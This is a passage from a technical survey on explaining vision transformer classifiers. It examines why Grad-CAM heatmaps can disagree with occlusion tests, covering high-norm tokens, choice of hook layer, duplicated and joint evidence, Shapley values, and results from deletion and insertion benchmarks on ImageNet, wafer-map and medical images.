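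Nishankar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM itself on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and gives every position access to the whole image. In the larger version of EfficientViT, Grad-CAM placed only 27% of its total brightness on the object, compared with 18% for a random map, and some maps were brightest in the corners. The final features also varied less across positions than Swin's, with a relative variation of 0.29 against 0.56 over 20 images. Global mixing, which Nishankar and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also has global attention and its Grad-CAM maps placed 56% of their brightness on the object. These brightness percentages measure agreement with the object's outline, so they don't show where the model's evidence was.

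### High-norm tokens

Some late tokens retain much less information about their own patches than others do. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found these tokens because DINOv2 worked unexpectedly badly with LOST, an algorithm that finds objects from a model's patch features. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots in uninformative background, and the tokens at those spots had very large norms (a token's norm is the length of its vector). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150, which would be four or five tokens in an image of 196 patches. The norms of these outliers were typically about ten times larger than those of the other tokens.

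The outliers separated from other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and only after the model was a third of the way through training. They appeared on patches very similar to their neighbours, such as plain sky, where the model could drop one patch's content without losing much information.

Darcet and colleagues then trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the outliers contained. The models predicted a patch's position correctly for 22.8% of outliers and 41.7% of ordinary tokens, and they also reconstructed its pixels less accurately from outliers. But they classified the whole image more accurately from outliers. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy was 79.1% from one outlier and 17.1% from one ordinary token. On ImageNet the gap was small, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the image model detects redundant patches and reuses their tokens to store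 information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis and colleagues reproduced the main findings but found that they don't hold for every model. Outliers also appeared in small models, including DeiT3-S. In DeiT3-M, the positions of outliers could be predicted about as accurately as those of ordinary tokens, though the error in reconstructing their pixels was nearly twice as large. In a small Swin model, the reconstruction error was slightly lower for outliers than for ordinary tokens. One DINOv2 model had attention peaks at tokens with ordinary norms, so a bright spot in an attention map isn't always a high-norm token, and an auditor needs to check the norms directly.

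### Registers and fixes without retraining

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the high-norm patch tokens by adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input sequence during training and discarding them at the output. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in most tests. On one dataset, LOST's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

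Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a small set of neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the feed-forward network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently large activations at the outlier positions. Copying those activations to another patch, and zeroing them elsewhere, moves the outlier there. Jiang and colleagues used this to move the outliers into an extra token at test time, which cleaned up the attention maps and left OpenCLIP's accuracy unchanged. When they zeroed the neurons without a substitute, ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model depends on these activations, though they need not be at any particular patch.

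Moving outliers onto misleading text added to an image also made the model less likely to misclassify the image, which is causal evidence that an outlier suppresses its own patch's content. Why training produces such neurons is still unknown.

Removing the high norms doesn't restore the link between tokens and patches. In Shi and colleagues' tests, adding registers to a ViT barely changed how often the highest-scoring patch fell inside the object's box (41.5% of images, compared with 42.7% without registers). Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found a related problem in large DINOv2 models with registers. They restricted the class token's last attention step to either the patches or the registers. The patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly in the small and base models, but in the giant model the registers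 came closer than the patches did. For one image, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the patch content it selected had almost no similarity to the attention step's full output.

None of these studies measures how high-norm tokens change a Grad-CAM map, so any link to Grad-CAM errors is an inference. The mechanism is simple, however. Before clipping, a patch's value is

$$\bar g \cdot A_i = \|\bar g\|\,\|A_i\|\cos\theta_i$$

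where $A_i$ is its token, $\bar g$ the pooled gradient and $\theta_i$ the angle between them. At the same angle, a token ten times as long gets ten times the value. If an ordinary patch on the terrier has a value of 0.4 and an outlier in the sky has 4.0, rescaling turns them into 0.1 and 1, so the dog nearly vanishes from the picture. If the outlier's value is negative, clipping turns it black instead. Taking tokens after a layer normalisation removes most of the difference in length, but the sky token would still hold information about the rest of the image.

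Jiang and colleagues' procedure would allow a direct test, in which one moves the outliers into an extra token, checks that the prediction stays the same, and compares the heatmaps before and after.

### Choosing a layer

In the two-patch example, using an earlier hook point corrects the location. The slopes at the inputs are 0.55 for the object and 0.45 for the background. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.5, so it scores the object 5.0 and the background 0, which matches the occlusion test's ranking.

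In a deep network, moving the hook point earlier makes Grad-CAM's channel weights less reliable. Each token entering the first block describes only its own patch, but its channels encode little more than colour and texture, and one averaged weight per channel has to approximate the effect of 12 blocks of further computation. A channel that responds to brown may raise the terrier logit next to an eye and lower it in a patch of soil, and a single weight can't express both. A late channel that responds to dog faces is more likely to have a similar effect wherever it is active, but by then the information may have moved to other tokens.

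Several measurements suggest that a hook point near the middle of the network would be a reasonable compromise. *From Edges to Depth* describes 2026 experiments that trained probes on individual patch tokens to detect object boundaries. The trained model's advantage over a randomly initialised one peaked at layers 5 and 6. Raghu and colleagues found that the part of the image that influences a token becomes much more global about halfway through the network. They also found that the residual path dominates the class token's updates in the first half, while attention and the feed-forward networks contribute more in the second. A hook point near the middle would therefore come before the class token gathers most of its information, so the gradients would cover more of that process than they do in block 12. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, it could also come before the high-norm tokens form.

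These measurements come from different models, and none of them tests Grad-CAM, so they are a reason to try the middle layers but don't show that those layers are always better. How much a late hook point misses also depends on the model. In DINOv2's giant version, Lappe and Giese found that the class token was already close to its final state before the last layer, so a map from that layer would cover only a small correction. In the three smaller versions, the class token still changed a great deal in the last layer, so a late map would miss less.

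## Why removing one patch can understate shared evidence

Even when a heatmap marks the right patches, it can disagree with an occlusion test, because hiding one patch leaves all the others visible. If they carry the same evidence as the hidden patch, the score may barely change.

Take two face patches and two grass patches from the terrier photograph, and let the score be the attention-weighted average of their evidence, as in the earlier single-head model. Each face patch has evidence of 4 and attention of 0.45. Each grass patch has evidence of 0 and attention of 0.05. The score is

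$$y = 0.45\times 4 + 0.45\times 4 + 0.05\times 0 + 0.05\times 0 = 3.6$$

Removing one face patch's token hands its attention to the other three in proportion to what they already had:

$$y_{-1} = \frac{0.45\times 4}{0.45+0.05+0.05} = 3.27$$

Removing one face patch lowers the score by 0.33, or 9%. Removing the other instead has the same effect, but removing both leaves only grass, and the score drops to 0. The two single-patch drops add up to 0.65, compared with 3.6 when both patches are removed together.

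Grad-CAM gives each face patch 4/4 = 1.0 and each grass patch 0, so it marks both face patches at full brightness. An auditor who only counts drops of 10% or more would mark neither. Both results are correct, because the face patches hold all the evidence and the model can do without either one if it still has the other.

The face patches still rank highest in both maps here, so a rank correlation would show no conflict. That changes if the model also uses evidence that isn't duplicated. Suppose a second attention head adds 0.6 to the score when it detects a watermark on one of the grass patches, and responds to nothing else.

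| Patch | Grad-CAM | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Face 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Grass with watermark | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Plain grass | 0 | −0.19 |

The watermark now tops the occlusion map, although removing both face patches would cost nearly nine times as much as removing the watermark patch.

The more patches carry the same evidence, the more removing one understates it. If ten face patches share the attention of 0.9 equally, removing one lowers the original score of 3.6 by 1.1%. With 80 such patches, as many as in the terrier's box in the first section, the drop is 0.13%.

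A heatmap may highlight both copies of the evidence for reasons unrelated to the duplication. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested explanation methods on inputs with two patches, either of which was enough for the full output. Extremal Perturbation tended to highlight only one of them. Most of the other methods highlighted both, but some of those may highlight everything. Guided backpropagation, for example, also highlighted a patch that had no effect on the output.

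### Evidence that needs two patches

Removing one patch at a time can instead overstate evidence that depends on a combination of patches. Suppose a model adds 4 to the score only when it detects both an ear and a muzzle, in separate patches. Removing either patch lowers the score by 4, so the two single-patch influences add up to 8, even though the patches together contributed only 4.

A quantity called the interaction distinguishes the two cases. For patches $a$ and $b$, with everything else left visible, it is

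$$I_{ab} = f(\text{both}) - f(a\text{ only}) - f(b\text{ only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

where $f$ is the score. The face patches in the first example have an interaction of 3.6 − 3.27 − 3.27 + 0 = −2.95, and the ear and muzzle have one of +4. If the effects of two patches simply add up, the interaction is zero.

No map with one number per patch can represent an interaction. Suppose the map gives the face patches the values $a$ and $b$. To predict what each patch adds alone and what they add together, it would need $a = 3.27$, $b = 3.27$ and $a + b = 3.6$. Whatever values it uses, the three errors add up to at least 2.95, the size of the interaction. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound of this kind for simple polynomials with overlapping terms. In the paper's calculations, the bound rose exponentially with the number of features. Scores for whole groups of features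 can bring the error to zero, but only if the groups match the combinations the function uses.

Some evidence suggests that trained transformers combine distant patches. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) restricted attention in a DINOv2 model to either nearby or distant patches. Attention beyond a radius of two patches largely determined both the final class token and the model's score on a test of recognising objects by the arrangement of their parts. ViT-B/16 scored lower on that test and depended less on distant patches. The experiment blocked whole ranges of attention, so it doesn't identify which patches matter together in a given photograph.

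### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a patch's average effect over all the orders in which one could add patches to the image. With the grass always present, the two face patches can arrive in two orders. The first to arrive raises the score from 0 to 3.27, and the second raises it from 3.27 to 3.6. Each patch therefore gets

$$\frac{3.27 + 0.33}{2} = 1.8$$

and the two values add up to the full score of 3.6. In general,

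$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of $n$ patches and $f(S)$ is the score when only the patches in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in $S$ come before patch $i$.

The credit each patch receives depends on which patches can be removed. If the grass patches can also be removed, and an image with no patches scores 0, each face patch receives 1.99 and each grass patch receives −0.19. The grass value is negative because grass draws attention away from the face.

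*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single coalition, the one in which every other patch is present. The paper calls this estimate unbiased when the features inside the hidden region are independent of those outside. That condition isn't sufficient, because the bias depends on whether the model adds up the patches' effects. Ears and muzzles could occur independently in the data, and occlusion would still give each patch 4 where the Shapley value is 2.

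Shapley values avoid double counting, but they hide the difference between duplicated and joint evidence. The face patches get 1.8 each and the ear and muzzle get 2 each, although removing either face patch alone has little effect on the model's score, while the model depends on having both the ear and the muzzle. To tell whether two patches hold duplicated or joint evidence, an auditor needs the interaction between them, or at least the score with both removed.

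### How much of a photograph a transformer can lose

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) provided early evidence that redundancy is common in vision transformers. The researchers set the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the accuracy over five runs. With half the patches hidden, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50, which is about the same size. With 80% hidden, a DeiT model was about 60% accurate, and with 90% hidden, the larger DeiT-B was 37% accurate.

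Hiding half the patches also changed DeiT-B's final class token less than it changed the corresponding features in ResNet-50. The class token's correlation with its full-image version was 0.77, compared with 0.13 for the ResNet-50 features.

The gap between the two kinds of network overstates the difference in their redundancy. Jain and colleagues showed that black patches disrupt a ResNet even when they cover nothing important, so its collapse doesn't show that the visible half lacked evidence. The finding about transformers, however, doesn't depend on the fill. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that ImageNet accuracy stayed stable when up to half of the patch tokens were dropped at random before the first block.

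DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on full images to 75.5% with 98 of the 196 patches hidden, or about 0.06 percentage points per patch, which implies that hiding a single patch has a very small effect on average. Between 50% and 90% hidden, accuracy fell by about 0.5 points per patch, eight times as fast. We would expect this pattern if evidence is duplicated across patches, because early removals have little effect while copies remain.

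Effects this small can make the rank correlation between a heatmap and an occlusion map low even when the two agree on the patches that matter. But an average over random patches is a poor guide to the effect of any particular patch, and accuracy doesn't reflect drops in probability that leave the top class unchanged.

A model that is robust to random removal can still depend on which half of the patches remains, as the masking experiment by Shi and colleagues showed. Robustness also depends on training. *CODI* (2026) presents a self-supervised training method whose models held up better than the comparison models when high-attention patches were masked. Their advantage under random masking was largest when most of the image was missing, which suggests that the training had spread the evidence over more patches. A redundancy estimate from one transformer therefore may not apply to another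 with the same architecture but different training.

### Several sufficient sets in one image

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) distinguishes two ways a classifier can keep its prediction when parts of an image are hidden. A compositional model combines evidence from many parts, so its confidence falls gradually as some of them are removed. A disjunctive model needs only a few parts, and any of several sets of parts can be enough.

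To tell them apart, the researchers divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 7 by 7 grids, blurred everything outside chosen squares, and searched for minimal sets of squares that kept at least 90% of the original probability. They then removed squares from these sets one at a time and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the original probability. The table gives averages per image for four of their models.

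| Model | Sufficient sets | Squares per set | Subsets keeping half the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S, distilled from a convolutional network | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

For DeiT-S, any of several sets of about 8 of the 49 squares is enough. The ordinary transformers are more compositional by this measure, while distillation makes DeiT-S more disjunctive. Part of the difference comes from set size, since a set of eight squares has 254 smaller non-empty subsets and a set of six has only 62. Further experiments suggested that the type of normalisation, more than attention itself, is the main cause of compositional behaviour.

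These sets can overlap, so nine sufficient sets don't amount to nine independent copies of the evidence. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, counted sets with no squares in common for VGG, an older convolutional network. Their widest search found only one in 79% of ImageNet images and two or more in 18%. (They also report a mean of 1.87 per image, which these percentages can't produce, so the true extent is uncertain.)

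A set of pixels that is sufficient on its own may stop being sufficient when more of the image appears. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025), a ResNet-50 classified a small set of pixels as a ladybug, the same set with a few more pixels from the photograph as a newt, and the full photograph as a ladybug. Whether a set counts as sufficient also depends on the criterion. The paper requires only that the class remain the top prediction. For one of its sufficient sets, the probability of "washbasin" was 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full photograph.

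### Removing groups

The direct way to detect shared evidence is to remove several patches at once. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) does this with a greedy search. The search removes the patch whose removal lowers the score most, retests every remaining patch without it, and repeats. In the opening example, removing the first face patch raises the second one's influence from 0.33 to 3.27, so the search finds it immediately.

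In a test on 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer, ViT-T, classified correctly, removing the 10% of patches that the greedy search chose first cut accuracy to 16%. Removing the same number in Grad-CAM's order left accuracy at about 79%. The greedy search chooses patches by trying out their removal, so it should be expected to do better in a removal test. The result shows that removing about 20 well-chosen patches can sharply reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's patches contained no evidence.

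A greedy search can still miss exact duplicates. Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate redundancy with a task in which a model adds up the digits in an image, counting repeated digits once. For an image with the digits 9, 9, 2 and 1, the answer is 12. Removing either 9 alone changes nothing, so a greedy search removes the 2 and then the 1, which lowers the answer by 3. Removing both 9s would have lowered it by 9.

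The table compares how many model passes several approaches need for 196 patches. The counts exclude the pass for the full image, except for exact Shapley values, which require it.

| Approach | Forward passes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single patches | 196 | Evidence that other patches repeat |
| Windows of 2 by 2 patches, moved one patch at a time | 169 | Copies further apart than the window |
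| All pairs | 19,110 | Evidence repeated in three or more patches |
| Greedy removal of 10 patches | 1,915 | Exact duplicates |
| Exact Shapley values for 9 large regions | 512 | Differences within a region |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 19,500 | Small effects, which sampling noise can hide |

Removing larger windows takes little compute and works well when the copies of the evidence are close together, as on a dog's face. It fails if the photograph shows two dogs at opposite edges. Removing a whole object that someone has outlined handles that case in a single pass, but it only tests the groups that person thought of.

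Exact Shapley values for all 196 patches would need about $10^{59}$ forward passes. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) makes the calculation feasible by merging a transformer's patches into 9 or 16 regions, each included or removed as a whole. Even with 16 regions, the calculation takes 65,536 passes.

Sampling keeps the individual patches but adds noise. In the two-face example, each random order gives a face patch either 3.27 or 0.33, so the average over 100 orders has a standard error of about 0.15. Sampling is also slower. On ViT-T, Sumiyasu and colleagues needed 17.9 seconds per image for sampled Shapley values, compared with 1.34 seconds for greedy removal up to the first misclassification and 0.15 seconds for Grad-CAM.

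How a test samples patches determines how many copies of the same evidence it can handle. Random masks that hide half the patches, as in RISE, remove both face patches about a quarter of the time. With ten copies, only about one mask in 1,000 removes them all. Adding patches in random order works better, because each copy has a one in ten chance of being added before the other nine and showing its full effect.

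## What experiments found when highlighted regions were removed

Most published tests of heatmaps remove regions cumulatively instead of one at a time, which reduces the problem of duplicated evidence. The usual summary is the deletion score:

1. Rank the regions from brightest to darkest in the heatmap.
2. Hide the highest-ranked few per cent, run the model and record the class probability.
3. Hide the next few per cent as well, and continue until nothing is left.
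4. Plot the probability against the fraction hidden and take the area under the curve.

Suppose the classifier's probability for a class falls from 0.90 to 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 as the test hides successive quarters of the image in ranked order. The deletion score is 0.31. If hiding the quarters in random order gives 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0 instead, the score is 0.54. A lower score is better because a good ranking places the influential regions early.

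The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds regions back, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, so a larger area under the score curve is better. If the insertion and deletion tests use the same fill, adding the top 30% of regions produces the same picture as hiding the bottom 70%. The insertion score therefore equals the area under a deletion curve that starts with the least important regions. Some benchmarks report the area for least-important-first removal minus the area for most-important-first removal, which amounts to insertion minus deletion.

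### Why these scores favour occlusion maps

Both scores are occlusion tests, so occlusion heatmaps tend to have an advantage on them. If the map and the test use the same fill, patch size and class score, removing the top patch in a single-patch occlusion map causes the largest possible first drop in the class score.

That advantage doesn't always last beyond the first removal. The example in the previous section has four patches: two face patches with the same evidence, a grass patch with a watermark, and a plain grass patch. Single-patch occlusion ranks the watermark first, while Grad-CAM ranks the two face patches first. The table shows the class score as patches are removed in each order.

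| Patches removed | Occlusion order | Grad-CAM order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
| 1 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 2.37 | 1.64 |

Occlusion is slightly ahead after one removal, but Grad-CAM removes both copies of the face evidence by the second step and ends with the better score. The rank correlation between the two removal orders is only 0.4. Grad-CAM can therefore score well on deletion even when its map clearly disagrees with a single-patch occlusion map.

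If a heatmap method and a deletion test fill hidden regions in the same way, the fill can distort both results. In *ViT-CX*, Xie, Li and colleagues describe a photograph of a goldfish that ViT-B/16 classified correctly with a probability of 0.998. When they blacked out the fish and left the background, the model still gave "goldfish" a probability of 0.973, apparently because the black area had the shape of a fish. When they added random noise to the hidden pixels, the probability fell to 0.005. A heatmap that outlined this fish perfectly could therefore get a poor deletion score with a black fill. A method that builds its maps from blacked-out images would give the fish low importance, and a deletion test with the same fill would not reveal the mistake.

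### Wafer maps and four kinds of model

Jia and colleagues compared several explanation methods on classifiers of semiconductor wafer maps. A wafer map shows which chips on a silicon disc passed or failed testing, and the pattern of failures helps engineers trace a fault. They used the WM-811K dataset, which has 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes, including "Center", "Edge-Ring", "Scratch" and, for wafers without a pattern, "None". They resized the maps to 64 by 64 pixels and kept each production lot within one part of the data, so that the models couldn't succeed by recognising a lot.

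The study trained two convolutional networks (DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with CBAM attention modules added) and two transformers (ViT-Tiny and Swin-Tiny). ViT-Tiny divides each map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Each model was trained three times from different random seeds, and each run contributed 198 test maps (22 per class), or 594 per model. One Swin-Tiny run failed to learn, so its seed was replaced. The deletion test changed pixels to zero, the value that encodes the background around the disc, and tracked the predicted class's probability over 20 steps.

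For ViT-Tiny, the main explanation method was attention rollout. It averages each block's attention weights over the heads, averages the result with an identity matrix to represent the residual path, and multiplies the matrices of all the blocks:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + I\right)R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The class token's row of the final product gives one value per patch, and these values are the same for every class because the calculation uses no gradients.

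The other three models have no class token, so Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the models' last spatial features. The table shows the deletion scores, but only the first column of numbers combines all three runs.

| Model and method | Three runs | One run | Random order | RISE | Blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
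| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

When hidden pixels were set to zero, rollout did much better than a random order, while Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks did about as well as chance. Hiding the top 5% of pixels lowered the probability by 0.36 for ViT-Tiny and by 0.03 for the ResNet. The gap remained on the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly. This is evidence against the explanation that ViT-Tiny, the weakest classifier, had a simpler decision rule that made its maps easier to test. Its balanced accuracy was 80%, compared with 90% for the convolutional networks.

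The RISE column gives results for one method, which averages random masks, on all four models. These results show that every model has regions whose removal quickly changes the prediction, so the poor Grad-CAM scores don't come from a lack of such regions. RISE's lead over the other methods is less informative, because RISE made its maps by setting pixels to zero and recording the class probability, as the test does.

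### Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny

Jia and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny, where it scored 0.492, slightly worse than the random order's 0.480 (lower is better). The class token's attention in the last block scored 0.367, rollout 0.221 and RISE 0.093. The attention score is the mean of three runs, which ranged from 0.340 to 0.401. The random, rollout and RISE scores come from a single run, and the Grad-CAM score appears to come from the same run, since the paper reports it next to rollout's single-run score.

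This result may come from blank heatmaps, so it doesn't establish that Grad-CAM finds nothing useful in a vision transformer. The paper's example Grad-CAM map for ViT-Tiny is blank, and the caption describes this as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. The paper gives the hook point only as the last transformer encoder layer. If that means the layer's output, the patch gradients there are exactly zero, because ViT-Tiny classifies from its class token. A blank map ranks no patch above any other, so the order of removal depends on how the software breaks ties.

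The zero-gradient explanation is an inference. A map can also be blank because every patch has a negative sum, which Grad-CAM clips to zero. Jia and colleagues report checking for nonzero gradients only in the two convolutional networks. Results from other transformers also suggest that the hook point is the problem. In Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI experiment, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order with attention masking. The figure of 0.492 is therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny. Repeating the test at the first layer normalisation of the last block, after checking that the patch gradients there aren't zero, would settle the question.

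The same doubt affects the paper's account of why rollout does better. Jia and colleagues start from the gap of about 0.30 between rollout on ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks, and divide it using the last-layer attention score:

$$\frac{0.492-0.367}{0.30}\approx 42\%, \qquad \frac{0.367-0.211}{0.30}\approx 52\%$$

They attribute the 42% to reading the attention weights directly instead of through gradients, and the 52% to combining 12 layers instead of using one. They say the split is approximate and depends on the order of the comparisons.

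If the Grad-CAM map was blank, the first share doesn't measure the benefit of reading attention directly. Replacing 0.492 with the random order's 0.480 gives nearly the same share, 38%, even though a random order uses no gradients. If a working Grad-CAM map scored 0.35, the share would be −6%. The second share is more reliable because its numerator compares two attention maps. Rollout adds an identity matrix and last-layer attention doesn't, but for a single layer this doesn't change the ranking of patches, since it scales all their values equally. So the experiment supports combining layers on this dataset, but it doesn't establish that attention is a better guide than gradients.

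### Coarse grids in Swin and DenseNet

Jia and colleagues included Swin-Tiny to test whether Grad-CAM's suitability depends on convolutions or on a grid of features at the end of the network. They conclude that the grid matters, since Swin's Grad-CAM score of 0.432 was better than those of the convolutional networks. But the single-run comparison gives only weak support for the claim that Grad-CAM suits Swin. Grad-CAM scored 0.440 against 0.475 for a random order (lower is better), and its insertion score was slightly worse than random (0.448 against 0.453).

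Low resolution may be one reason for the poor result. On a 64-pixel wafer map, Swin's last stage has a grid of only 2 by 2 cells, so Grad-CAM produces four values, one for each quarter of the wafer. Interpolating between them can't produce a peak in the middle, so the heatmap can't single out a defect at the centre.

Grad-CAM and an occlusion test also disagreed on DenseNet121, which is not a transformer. For one wafer with a central cluster of failures, the Grad-CAM map was brightest in the lower-left corner, while the occlusion map highlighted the centre. Token mixing and class tokens can't explain this, because DenseNet has neither, but a coarse grid might. A standard DenseNet121 shrinks its input by a factor of 32, which would also leave a 2 by 2 grid on these wafers. Grad-CAM maps from both convolutional networks did look much the same from one wafer to the next, with a blob in one quarter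 of the image. An auditor who sees this disagreement in a transformer should therefore consider the map's resolution as well as causes specific to transformers.

### Changing the fill reverses the ranking

When Jia and colleagues replaced pixels with a blurred copy instead of zeros, rollout on ViT-Tiny went from the best score to the second worst, at 0.693. The ResNet's Grad-CAM maps, which with zeros had done no better than random, scored best at 0.559.

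Their explanation is that blur leaves some of the evidence in place. Rollout tends to mark small, sharply defined spots, and blurring these spots mixes in neighbouring pixels from the same defect. This seems plausible, since a cluster 15 pixels wide would still be visible as a smudge after blurring the whole wafer at their standard deviation of 3 pixels. The class probability might then stay high regardless of the order of removal. They report random orders only for zero fill, so it is unclear whether any blur score is better than chance.

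Neither fill is neutral. A zero inside the disc means "no chip here", which is rare on real wafers, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such holes may make the image unlike the training data.

### Photographs of defective products

The study's second dataset, MVTec AD, has 5,354 photographs of objects and surfaces such as carpet, leather and transistors. Jia and colleagues pooled all 15 categories and fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish good items from defective ones. They tested one run per model on 200 images of defects. The last column in the table gives each heatmap's overlap with an expert's mask of the defect, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

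| Model and method | Deletion score | RISE deletion score | Overlap with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three models with a final grid of features, even though the deletion test, like RISE, is a form of occlusion. When each of the four models was explained with its own method, ViT-Tiny's rollout maps had the worst deletion score but the best overlap with the defects. Those maps matched the defect outlines better than they identified the regions the model relied on. The study has no Grad-CAM scores for ViT-Tiny on these photographs, so it doesn't show how Grad-CAM would perform on a model with a class token.

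RISE's deletion scores may reflect a problem with the test. With a finer grid of masks, its score for ViT-Tiny rose to 0.989 on 50 images. A deletion score is the average probability over the whole removal process, so the model must have remained almost certain of its answer even when most of the photograph was missing. One likely reason is that a hole in a product looks like a defect, so hiding the real defect would leave the answer unchanged. This would also make RISE's maps unreliable, because they come from images full of such holes. Jia and colleagues offer a different explanation, that pretrained models encode images in very different ways, but no experiment directly supports either one.

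### ImageNet benchmarks

Early benchmarks used the name Grad-CAM for different maps, including the attention map that served as Chefer and colleagues' baseline. Xie and colleagues (2023) tested a more varied set of methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B with a distillation token. The table gives deletion scores followed by insertion scores. Neither rollout nor the method Chefer and colleagues proposed applies to Swin, because it has no class token.

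| Method | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.212, 0.456 | 0.250, 0.743 | 0.356, 0.693 |
| Rollout | 0.251, 0.517 | 0.406, 0.642 | — |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.201, 0.542 | 0.286, 0.717 | — |
| Occlusion | 0.291, 0.571 | 0.380, 0.801 | 0.448, 0.752 |
| RISE | 0.234, 0.581 | 0.366, 0.759 | 0.416, 0.727 |
| ViT-CX | 0.161, 0.620 | 0.211, 0.802 | 0.271, 0.761 |

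On deletion, Grad-CAM did better than rollout, occlusion and RISE on every model to which those methods apply. The wafer result was the opposite, with rollout far ahead of Grad-CAM. On DeiT-B, Grad-CAM also beat Chefer and colleagues' method on both deletion and insertion. On insertion, however, occlusion and RISE beat Grad-CAM on every model, and on ViT-B/16 Grad-CAM had the lowest score in the table. It is unclear why, because Xie and colleagues don't specify the hook point they used for Grad-CAM.

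Duplicated evidence within an image may help explain why the occlusion map doesn't get the best score on the deletion test. Xie and colleagues masked each photograph in dozens of ways and found that for 21% of ImageNet validation images, ViT-B/16's average adjusted score for the correct class stayed above 0.9. Hiding one region of such an image changes the score little, so the order of regions in its occlusion map may depend on tiny differences.

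Xie and colleagues' own method, ViT-CX, did best on both scores for all three models. It turns the patch tokens' channels into masks, groups similar masks, and measures the class score with each group's mask applied. To reduce artefacts like the goldfish silhouette, it adds noise to the hidden areas and corrects for the noise's effect. Because it builds its maps by masking the input, it shares some of RISE's built-in advantage. But RISE scored much worse, so masking alone doesn't explain the result.

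The benchmark also shows why deletion scores should be read alongside insertion scores. On ViT-B/16, integrated gradients had a better deletion score (0.184) than Grad-CAM, but an insertion score of only 0.263. Its maps tend to consist of scattered pixels. Removing these can disrupt a model even if they carry little evidence, while adding them to an empty image gives the model almost nothing to recognise. Brocki and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they filled removed areas with blur, and warn that a good score from removing the most important pixels first may come from such artefacts.

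### Medical images

In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout, the class-specific version of rollout also used in the breast MRI experiment. They fine-tuned four transformers and tested them on 520 blood cell images and 117 breast ultrasound images. One of the transformers was DINO, a predecessor of DINOv2 that also learns from images without labels. The table gives the deletion scores.

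| Model | Cells, Grad-CAM | Cells, rollout | Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | Ultrasound, rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
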